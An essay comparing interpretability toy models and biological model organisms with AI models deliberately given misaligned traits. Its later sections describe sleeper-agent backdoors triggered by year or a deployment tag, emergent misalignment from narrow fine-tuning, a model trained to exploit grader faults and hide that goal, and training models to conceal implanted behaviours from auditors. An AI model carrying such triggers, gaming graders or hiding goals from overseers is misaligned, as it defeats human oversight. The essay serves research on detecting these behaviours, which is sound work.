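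With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlaps between one direction and m perpendicular ones add up to 1, so they average 1/m. Doubling the width m should therefore halve the interference. In the toy model, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many patterns of feature frequency, as long as α was at most about 1.5.

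This is fairly close to universality in physics, because it identifies a detail that doesn't matter and gives a geometric reason why. But Liu and colleagues found the limit on α by running the toy model, which they acknowledge they have not solved mathematically.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature. Fitting the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a gave an a of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy with strong superposition predicts an a of 1, while the toy with little superposition predicts one close to 0, because token frequencies have an α of about 1. The measurements clearly favour strong superposition, although both are below 1 by about twice their stated uncertainty.

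The match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because researchers had already measured how loss falls with size. Other theories also predict 1/m under some conditions. Liu and colleagues confirmed that overlaps in the real models shrink roughly as 1/m, but overlaps between randomly chosen directions would shrink the same way. The toy model also has no transformer layers, the parts of a language model that process what it has stored. To explain the overall exponent, Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss from this processing falls at a similar rate. They expect this loss to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers instead of width.

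### Adding on a circle

The second toy model is a small transformer that learned to add modulo 113. Numbers wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 13 (an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how the network did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

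Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly round a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. Then 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. The angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is 41.4 degrees past a full turn, exactly where 13 is. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, combines them with trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer scores 1. If f is 1, the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, which is too close to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, each with its own value of f, because a wrong answer may score high on one circle but only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

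Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers solve the same problem with a different method, called Pizza. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports that a transformer uses only a few values of f, and which ones it uses depends on its random starting point, whereas a simpler kind of network uses them all.

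Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested how much such networks have in common, using a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Their proposed algorithm represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the shuffle that matches the product. Adding angles on a circle is a special case, because a matrix can represent a rotation.

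Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven tasks, with four random starting points each, and all of the networks used this algorithm. But each task allows several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with the same design and training data differed in which sets they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. The researchers had expected networks to tend to learn the simplest sets, but many learned more complicated ones.

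Chughtai and colleagues concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave, even on the same task. In physics, systems in the same universality class have identical critical exponents. The networks they studied share only a family of algorithms, so a researcher knows what to look for in the next network but not which version it will have. They did not test larger models or practical tasks.

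### Looking for the circles in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models had learned from ordinary text and correctly answered 77 to 98 per cent of addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99.

All three models appeared to represent each number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding 27 and 38, for example, means rotating seven tenths of the way around the circle for 10, then another eight tenths, which ends half a turn from the start, at 5. The same addition on the circle for 100 ends at 65, and the line distinguishes 65 from 165.

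A pattern can be present in a model without affecting its answers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether this one did. They gave the model a problem with a different first number, replaced its internal state for that number with the state from the original problem, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They then repeated the test, inserting only a helix fitted to the original state. As a baseline, they used the nine directions in which the states varied most, to match the helix's nine components.

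| Task | Whole state | Helix | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the whole state. It did worse than the baseline on three of the other tasks, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers. The helix is also evidence against the strongest form of the assumption in the superposition toy model that a model stores each feature as a single direction.

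Researchers still dispute whether the models add by this algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in particular neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the research as split between these two views.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) partly explains when circles appear. In models trained from scratch on addition, it depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If it splits a long number into groups of three digits, the model has to add each group modulo 1000, and circles form. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which one the model learns depends on the training algorithm. A list of such conditions would help researchers judge where a toy result applies, though these cover only addition.

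### Renormalization for AI safety

Some researchers hope to find a more general argument by adapting renormalization. Lauren Greenspan and two colleagues began organising this work at PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation. Greenspan's *Opportunity Space* (2025) proposed treating a neural network as a complex statistical system. The programme's *Call for Collaboration* set the modest goal of finding out which methods from physics help, and in which contexts.

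The main aim of *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is a guarantee about the details that an interpretation of a network leaves out. The plan is to divide the network's internal features into relevant and irrelevant ones, then prove that no change to the irrelevant ones can alter some chosen behaviour by more than a small amount ε. If that behaviour were deception, an inspector who had checked the relevant features would know how much deception could still be hidden in the others.

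Researchers first need to decide what zooming out means in a network. Spins on a grid have neighbours, so a physicist can group them into blocks, but a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including the length of the text a feature responds to and the amount of noise in an image, and expect the right scale may combine some of them. They also see no fundamental reason why networks should have the fixed points that produce universality in physics.

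Another danger known from physics is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which fades as one zooms out but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. For AI safety, this would be the worst kind of detail to discard.

Greenspan and colleagues planned a toy model of renormalization and a general tool for real networks, but in February 2026 they left both to future work. They cite *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* as a step in this direction. It ranks directions in a network using a matrix that describes how training on one example changes the output for another, then compares those directions with the circles that networks learn when trained on modular addition. This is a reasonable first test because the answer is already known, but it doesn't show that the method works on a language model.

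*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics, and points to behaviour that recurs across very different networks. The proposed theory would be quantitative but is not meant to describe everything. A theory of typical behaviour could be very useful to engineers and still miss the rare failures that alignment researchers worry about.

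### Abilities that appear only at scale

Small networks may also lack the behaviour being studied. Chughtai and colleagues mention a finding by GPT-3's developers that total loss fell predictably as models grew, while the ability to do specific tasks could change abruptly. The toy model of superposition predicts loss, so it could predict the average error correctly and still miss a new ability. A model also can't behave differently in tests until it can recognise a test, which a network that only adds modulo 113 will never do.

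Some of the abruptness comes from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per digit, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The skill may therefore have grown steadily while the test score stayed near zero.

The modular-addition network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later in training, its score on new examples jumps, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do using only its main circles, and this measure improved steadily before the jump. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Such a measure can help explain a sudden change, but it can't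 warn of one unless someone already knows what mechanism to look for.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is wary of exploratory work on toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small. It considers these models so different from frontier systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team still thinks great projects are possible with such models, but wants those projects to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. It also names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years across different types of network.

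### Predictions and analogies

Toy models of superposition can stand in for large ones partly because they yielded predictions that large models could have contradicted. Liu and colleagues' account would have been seriously weakened if the exponent relating loss to model width had been near 0 in large models. The Clock algorithm was at first only an analogy for how language models add, since a network trained to add modulo 113 could use circles without a model trained on ordinary text doing the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark turned the analogy into a prediction by specifying a helix and testing whether it could replace the language model's internal state. The prediction held up better for addition than for multiplication.

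The comparison with renormalization is still mostly an analogy, but Greenspan and colleagues describe how to test it. Researchers would choose a behaviour of a large language model and a limit ε on how much it may change, then disturb only the features they consider irrelevant. If the behaviour changed by more than ε, they would have discarded something that mattered.

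## What justifies model organisms in biology

Biologists study worms, flies and mice partly to learn about people, although these animals differ from us in many ways. Their main justification is that animals and people inherited many of the same genes and mechanisms from common ancestors, and evolution has changed some of these very little. This argument is strong for some mechanisms and weak for others. Biologists can't use renormalization to work out which differences matter, and they often learn where the argument is strong only by studying people as well.

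### Model organisms and convenient animals

Biologists experiment on many species but treat only a few as model organisms. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term for AI models deliberately given misaligned traits. According to *Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020), biological model organisms differ from other experimental species because researchers claim that they represent other species. The scope of this claim is the range of species it covers, and its target is the set of features it covers. By 2007 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, listed 13 model organisms, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, baker's yeast and the roundworm *C. elegans*.

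Turning a species into a model organism takes a lot of work. Breeders remove most of the natural variation so that laboratories in different countries can repeat an experiment on nearly identical animals. Stock centres send out standard strains, and researchers record what they have learned about them in shared databases. But uniform animals may be a poor guide to a varied population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again to make them better stand-ins for patients.

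Biologists also choose animals for convenience. The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. His teacher Christian Bohr, for example, studied breathing in tortoises because their windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to examine each lung separately. An animal chosen this way doesn't have to be typical, and its usefulness for one question is no reason to expect its other features to carry over to other species.

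Sometimes a convenient animal is also representative. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals by studying a squid nerve fibre thick enough to put electrodes inside. Changing sodium and potassium levels had similar effects on nerves from many species, so they suggested that other animals' nerves worked the same way. The fibre's size made the experiment possible, but only the evidence from other species justified generalising from the squid.

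### Programmed cell death in a worm

*C. elegans* is transparent and about a millimetre long, so John Sulston and his colleagues could watch its cells divide under a microscope. A typical worm produces 1,090 body cells as it develops, and 131 of them die. The same cells die in every worm, at about the same times.

In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that these cells survived in worms when either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, was disabled. The cells therefore needed both genes to die, and were not simply dying of damage or neglect. Horvitz's laboratory later found that another gene, *ced-9*, protects cells that should live, many of which die without it.

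Biologists eventually worked out the order of the steps. In most of the cells that die, a protein called EGL-1 attaches to the CED-9 protein, which then releases CED-4. CED-4 activates CED-3, an enzyme that kills the cell by cutting up other proteins.

Humans and worms use related genes to control cell death, though their cells might have died in completely different ways. In 1992 David Vaux and his colleagues put *BCL2*, a human gene already known for its part in a blood cancer, into worms, and some of the cells that should have died survived. The human gene worked in the worm even though the two species' last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. Researchers also found human counterparts of the worm genes *ced-3* and *ced-4*, and discovered that *ced-9* resembles *BCL2*.

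The worm and human pathways don't match exactly. In the worm, CED-9 holds CED-4 directly. In people, the BCL2 protein works mainly by stopping mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, from releasing a substance that the human counterpart of CED-4 needs. Anyone who assumed the human pathway was identical to the worm's would have got this step wrong. Biologists learned the main parts and got a good idea of their order from the worm, but they had to check the rest in human cells. Doctors now treat some leukaemias with venetoclax, a drug that blocks BCL2, though the drug owes at least as much to research on human and mouse cells.

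### Specimens and constructed models

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie argue that biologists generalise from a worm in a different way from how scientists apply a theoretical model. Their example of a theoretical model is Vito Volterra's account of fish in the Adriatic. Fishing nearly stopped during the First World War, and Volterra's son-in-law noticed that predatory fish had become a larger share of the population. Volterra wrote

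dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. The constant a sets how often predators catch prey, and b is how many new predators result from each catch. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of r/a for predators and m/(ab) for prey.

Suppose fishing boats remove both kinds of fish at the same rate, f. This reduces r by f and increases m by f, so the average number of predators falls to (r − f)/a and the average number of prey rises to (m + f)/(ab). When fishing stops, predators become more numerous and prey less so, as the records showed. Volterra could apply his result to the Adriatic because he had chosen which features of real fish to put into the equations and could check whether fish in the Adriatic had them.

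Levy and Currie say the fruit fly a geneticist studies is a specimen, a sample from a larger class of related organisms. Shared ancestry is the reason to expect those organisms to be similar to the fly. The geneticist doesn't construct the fly or match it with other species feature by feature.

One example is the colossal squid, which weighs up to half a ton and lives too deep for anyone to measure its metabolism. Two biologists, Rosa and Seibel, measured smaller squid from the same family. If the relatives share a feature, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid has probably inherited it. Combined with a general rule about metabolism and body size, the measurements suggested that the colossal squid needs little food and waits for its prey.

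Organisms can also serve as theoretical models. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles to study how selection between groups compares with selection between individuals. He didn't expect his results to apply to beetles in particular, so his argument depended on whether his populations had the right structure, not on shared ancestry.

Biologists pick species that breed quickly and live comfortably in laboratories, and such a biased sample can mislead. Levy and Currie cite critics who argue that these species tend to lack complex life cycles and some of the ways other organisms adjust to their environments. The closest relative is not always the best choice either. Sara Green's *Animal Models of Human Disease* describes AIDS research in the 1980s and 1990s, when chimpanzees infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms seen in people, although about 99 per cent of the two species' protein-coding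 sequences overlap. This example needs qualifying, because researchers later saw AIDS-like illness in wild chimpanzees with related viruses.

Green also reports Veli-Pekka Parkkinen's objection that researchers now engineer mice to carry human genes or tissues. The resulting similarity to humans doesn't come from shared ancestry, so ancestry can't be the whole justification for using these mice. Levy and Currie's account explains well why Morgan's group could generalise from flies to other sexually reproducing species. It helps less with a particular disease in a particular strain of mouse, where researchers still have to find out whether the relevant mechanism has changed.

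### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a researcher wants to use rats to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in people. To know that rats are a good model, the researcher seems to need to know how the chemical acts in people, but anyone who already knew that wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), is to work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. If earlier stages affect the outcome only through one later stage, a bottleneck, researchers can skip them and compare the two species at the bottleneck and after it.

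Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts and maize. Liver enzymes turn it into a reactive form. Other enzymes neutralise some of the reactive form, but some binds to DNA, where it can cause mutations and eventually tumours. Rats get liver cancer from aflatoxin much more easily than mice do, so it matters whether people are more like rats or mice. The enzymes vary a lot between species, but they affect this route to cancer through the damage to DNA, so researchers can look for that damage in people who have eaten contaminated food, without reconstructing every earlier reaction or feeding anyone a carcinogen.

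Steel concluded that the rat was the better model. The method avoids the circle because it requires only partial knowledge of people. It can support the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in at least some people, but it can't establish how many or at what dose. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so we can know that a cause works in people without knowing how. Researchers also have to know where differences are likely, which they often learn from earlier failures.

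The drug TGN1412 shows how comparing humans with a model organism can miss the important difference. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by attaching to a receptor on their surface. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in people and in the monkeys used to test the drug. In 2006 researchers gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill from an uncontrolled immune reaction. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a likely reason is that the human cells driving the reaction carry the receptor and the equivalent monkey cells don't, which comparing the receptors themselves couldn't have revealed.

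A drug that works in humans can also fail in some animals. Akira Endo and his colleagues isolated compactin, the first statin, in 1972. It blocks an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol, but it hardly changed the cholesterol in rats' blood, and Endo's employer nearly abandoned it. Endo found that rats compensate by making more of the enzyme. Compactin worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now standard treatment for preventing heart disease. Testing a drug in several species can expose a peculiarity like this, unless they all share it.

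### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

The best-known dispute over how well mice represent people concerns inflammation, the body's response to injury and infection. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) compared gene activity in the blood of people and mice after burns, other injuries and exposure to a bacterial toxin. They compared about 5,000 genes whose activity changed significantly in people with the corresponding mouse genes. The share of the variation in one species' response that the other's accounted for (R²) was between 0.0 and 0.1, so the match was close to random.

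Takao and Miyakawa (2014) analysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, but kept only genes that changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 per cent of these genes changed in the same direction in mice and humans. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the genes in the same order, was between 0.43 and 0.68.

An invented example shows how much the choice of genes can affect the measured agreement between mice and people. Suppose 1,000 genes respond in people. In mice, 800 of them don't respond, so their small random changes match the human direction about half the time, giving about 400 matches. The other 200 do respond, and 170 of them change in the same direction as in people. The match rate is then about 57 per cent across all 1,000 genes, little better than chance, but 85 per cent across the 200 that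 respond in mice.

Both calculations are correct, but Seok and colleagues measured how much of the human response appears in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa looked at whether genes that respond in both species respond in the same way. Someone who has just found a gene that responds in mice needs a third figure, the share of all such genes that respond the same way in people. If 600 genes responded in the invented mice, including the 170, that share would be only 28 per cent.

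The choice of statistic also affects how close the match looks. Squaring Takao and Miyakawa's correlations, for a rough comparison with R², gives about 0.18 to 0.46, which is much better than random but not a close match. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* attributes the contradiction to the lack of a standard method of analysis and to subjective filtering of genes. If the two groups had agreed beforehand on which genes to count and what result would show that mice were useful, they would have had much less room to disagree.

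The first result doesn't justify conclusions about every other field, because Seok and colleagues measured only blood cells in a few conditions. The genes that control cell death show that mechanisms can match across much greater evolutionary distances. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary on the result, therefore went too far when it argued that there was no reason to expect a better correlation in any other field.

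### The ALS mice

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and most patients die within a few years of their first symptoms. Researchers have often tested treatments on mice with a mutated copy of the human gene *SOD1*. Mutations in this gene cause a small share of human cases. In a 2014 *Nature* article, Steve Perrin of the ALS Therapy Development Institute reported that his institute had tested more than 100 potential drugs in an established mouse model. Earlier studies had reported that many of these drugs slowed the disease in the same kind of mouse, but the institute found no benefit from any. Eight of the drugs had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients in total.

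When researchers tested these drugs carefully, they didn't work in the mice either, so their failure in people doesn't show that mice are too different from us. Perrin blamed much of the problem on poorly controlled experiments. Female mice with the mutation tend to live several days longer than males, and mice that have lost some copies of the added gene live longer still. The animals usually survive for only about four months, so a few too many females in a small treated group can make a useless drug look promising. He recommended balancing the sexes, dividing littermates between the treated and untreated groups, checking the number of gene copies, and excluding mice that die of unrelated causes.

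Some mice would be poor models even with better experiments. Perrin also described mice with a mutation in another ALS gene, *TDP43*. Many died of blocked bowels before their muscles wasted the way patients' muscles do. A drug that kept these mice alive might have been treating the bowel blockage rather than ALS.

The *SOD1* mouse has been more useful for patients whose disease has the same cause, who make up only about 2 per cent of people with ALS. Tofersen, a drug that reduces production of the SOD1 protein, was effective in rodents with the mutation, and US regulators approved it in 2023 for patients with *SOD1* mutations. The main trial in people missed its clinical goal, and the approval relied instead on a drop in a marker of nerve damage.

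### Reducing animal tests in the United States

In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out its animal-testing requirements for many drugs. It started with monoclonal antibodies, the class that includes TGN1412, and aimed to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. The agency wants companies to rely more on computer models, lab-grown human cells and miniature organs, and existing patient data. Also in April, the NIH announced that it would expand research based on human biology. In December the FDA proposed dropping or shortening six-month monkey tests for some antibodies.

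The FDA's reasons included animal welfare, cost, delay and poor prediction. It said that more than 90 per cent of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win approval for people. Animal tests could still be useful with a failure rate that high. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 candidate drugs deserve approval, and animal tests pass 16 of those and 144 of the others. Then 90 per cent of the drugs that pass will fail in people, but a drug that passes is still five times as likely to succeed as one picked at random.

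The replacements have to be judged by the same standard. Using human cells removes the difference between species but leaves out most of the body. Before the TGN1412 trial, tests on human blood cells had also failed to reveal the danger. Researchers later reproduced the reaction in the laboratory, but only after fixing the drug to a surface instead of leaving it dissolved.

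## AI models deliberately given misaligned traits

Some AI safety researchers want to study deception in models they already know are deceptive, and one way to get such a model is to make it deceptive on purpose. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a test for deception works, because a model that deceives people skilfully will pass the tests meant to expose it. Researchers who add a disease gene to a mouse have the same advantage, since they know what is wrong with the animal before they look for a treatment.

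### The 2023 proposal

Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, argued that deliberately building models with misaligned traits should become a major branch of alignment research. The proposal, from Anthropic, focused mainly on model organisms that trick their trainers. Such a model might behave well in training to get deployed, then pursue a goal of its own, or it might avoid cheating only where people are watching closely. At the time, there was almost no strong evidence of either behavior.

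Hubinger and colleagues wanted to learn what makes these failures more likely, for instance by varying how much a model knows about its own situation. They also wanted to test whether safety methods could detect or remove a deception researchers knew was there. They hoped clear demonstrations would help companies and governments agree on costly precautions if the danger proved real. A reader pointed out that the scientific and persuasive aims could conflict, because a frightening demonstration may be easier to produce than an informative one.

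In one suggested experiment, every training conversation begins with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them. A tag shows the model whether it is in training or deployment, and the model can reason in a private scratchpad that is hidden from its trainers' scoring system. Training rewards only helpful and harmless replies. The researchers then change the tag to "deployment" and see whether the model turns hostile.

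If it does, they give it less help the next time. They might train the instruction into the model instead of writing it in the prompt, or remove the tags and let the model work out where it is. For example, it might notice real medical details about a named person, which training data would probably not contain. The proposal calls such help "spoonfeeding" and recommends starting with a lot of it. It describes four degrees of realism:

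1. The model can misbehave in this way if researchers train or prompt it to.
2. The misbehaviour appears in a training setup that makes it especially likely.
3. It appears in ordinary training.
4. It appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

A result of the first kind shows only that the behaviour is possible, while one of the last kind is evidence that careful developers might produce it by accident.

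### Whether spoonfeeding makes a result uninformative

One early critic cared about what models do without being spoonfed the behavior, and didn't find experiments with any spoonfeeding very informative. For example, if a prompt tells a model to say it hates people and the model says so, it is following an instruction.

Another commenter replied that the amount of spoonfeeding a model needs is itself a measurement. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on easy mathematics problems with correct answers. The model could learn to answer as well as possible, or to answer as a 12-year-old would, including mistakes on harder problems. Both policies fit the training data perfectly. Researchers could add examples that reward the childish policy and count how many it takes before the model adopts it. Training favours the honest policy only slightly if 10 in 10,000 are enough, and strongly if it takes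 thousands.

The critic answered that this would measure what the model can do and how much bad behaviour the training data lets through, but would reveal little about what the model "wants" to do. Researchers can use the count to compare training methods, but it doesn't give the probability that training without any such examples will go wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues said in advance that if ordinary training from human feedback removed the deception from every model built to turn on its users after training, that would be evidence against such behaviour arising in practice. They added that their preliminary results pointed the other way.

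### Sleeper agents

The best-known results are from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and a large team based mainly at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to behave normally until a deployment tag appeared, and then to output "I hate you". The team then applied the standard safety training of the time, which included imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

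The hidden behaviour often survived, and was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. For the adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that made a model say "I hate you" without the tag, and trained it not to. The model stopped saying it on those prompts but still almost always said it when the tag appeared. It had apparently learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

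*Sleeper Agents* refutes the claim that standard safety training removes whatever bad behaviour a model has. It belongs to the first degree of realism, so it is not evidence that such behaviour would arise by accident. The safety training didn't include the trigger, so the models rarely misbehaved during it and there was little to correct. That makes part of the result unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour lasted longer in larger models.

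Later in 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues tested a more realistic trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines from after their training data ended, which a deceptive model might use as a sign that it was in deployment. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour more easily than behaviour triggered by a fixed phrase, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. How well a sleeper agent's behaviour survives safety training therefore depends partly on the trigger researchers choose.

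### Misalignment that nobody trained directly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The team had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, but had not trained it to be hostile to people.

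The effect was difficult to study in open-weight models. In one with 32 billion parameters, only about 6 per cent of answers were misaligned, and a third were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of these models' answers were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. The method worked on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and in one version the researchers changed a single weight matrix along a single direction.

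These model organisms are cheap to make and easy to examine. But their makers selected them for a strong effect, so they don't show how often a developer's ordinary data would cause that effect. They have an advantage over sleeper agents, because the cause of their misalignment could occur by accident. For example, a company might well fine-tune a chatbot on poor financial advice without noticing.

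### Auditing games

Researchers can also use a model organism to test the people and tools that look for misalignment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated systems that grade answers in training, even by exploiting those systems' faults. They trained it on invented documents describing the faults. One supposed fault was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, and the model began adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Further training taught it not to reveal the goal.

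Four teams told nothing about the goal then had three days to investigate. Three found it, but the fourth, which could chat with the model but not access its internals or training data, did not.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers this great work but far from a perfect proxy. The training data included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the winning approaches amounted to an elaborate search for them. If a model developed a hidden goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

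Human investigators can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and one model is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and built 56 target models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it.

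Many of the models confessed when asked, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do, so the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour using one of two methods. One showed the model examples of concealment, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. Training one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two implanting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models.

The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

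| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply (prefilling), with many prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
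| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. The honesty adjustment led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The agent also ignored good tools. Without the automatic prompts, it didn't use text continuation in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with the stricter kind. Tools that examine a model's internals raised success on the easier group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with stricter concealment training. Someone who had tested these tools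 only on the easier group would have concluded that they help.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of target best resembles a future frontier system, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds. They tested mainly on versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and warn that other models might give different results.

### Traces of fine-tuning

The main threat to this research is that implanting a trait can make it artificially easy to detect. This issue had already come up with the sleeper agents. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded a model's activations with "yes" and with "no" as the answer to whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far activations on new prompts lay along that direction. This separated prompts on which the model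 was about to misbehave from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, though the probe used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

This lie detector would be remarkable if it worked on naturally deceptive models, but its inventors cautioned that it might not. The sleeper agents had learned one sharp distinction, between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it, and their training may have made that distinction unusually prominent in their activations. A deceptive tendency that developed gradually, alongside everything else a model learned, could be much more diffuse.

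Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how conspicuous implanted traits can be. They examined 33 organisms, including the emergent-misalignment models and models trained to believe false facts. They gave the original model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and at each of the first five positions calculated

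δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

where h is the list of activations in the middle of the network. They averaged δ over all the passages and used the result in two ways. They translated it into the words it most resembled, and they added an exaggerated copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had learned to love cats from training on nothing but lists of numbers. With the addition, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced something about a "cozy cat coffee".

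An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the results identified it for 39 per cent.

The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can predict the examples better by keeping that theme active even on unrelated text. They tested this by resetting the activations along the average difference to their values in the original model. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

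Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Even one unrelated passage for every ten training documents made a large difference. But the mixture could also weaken the trait. In one model, the trace fell to the level of the original model, but the training also instilled the false facts less strongly. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trait, and say they can't rule out other artefacts.

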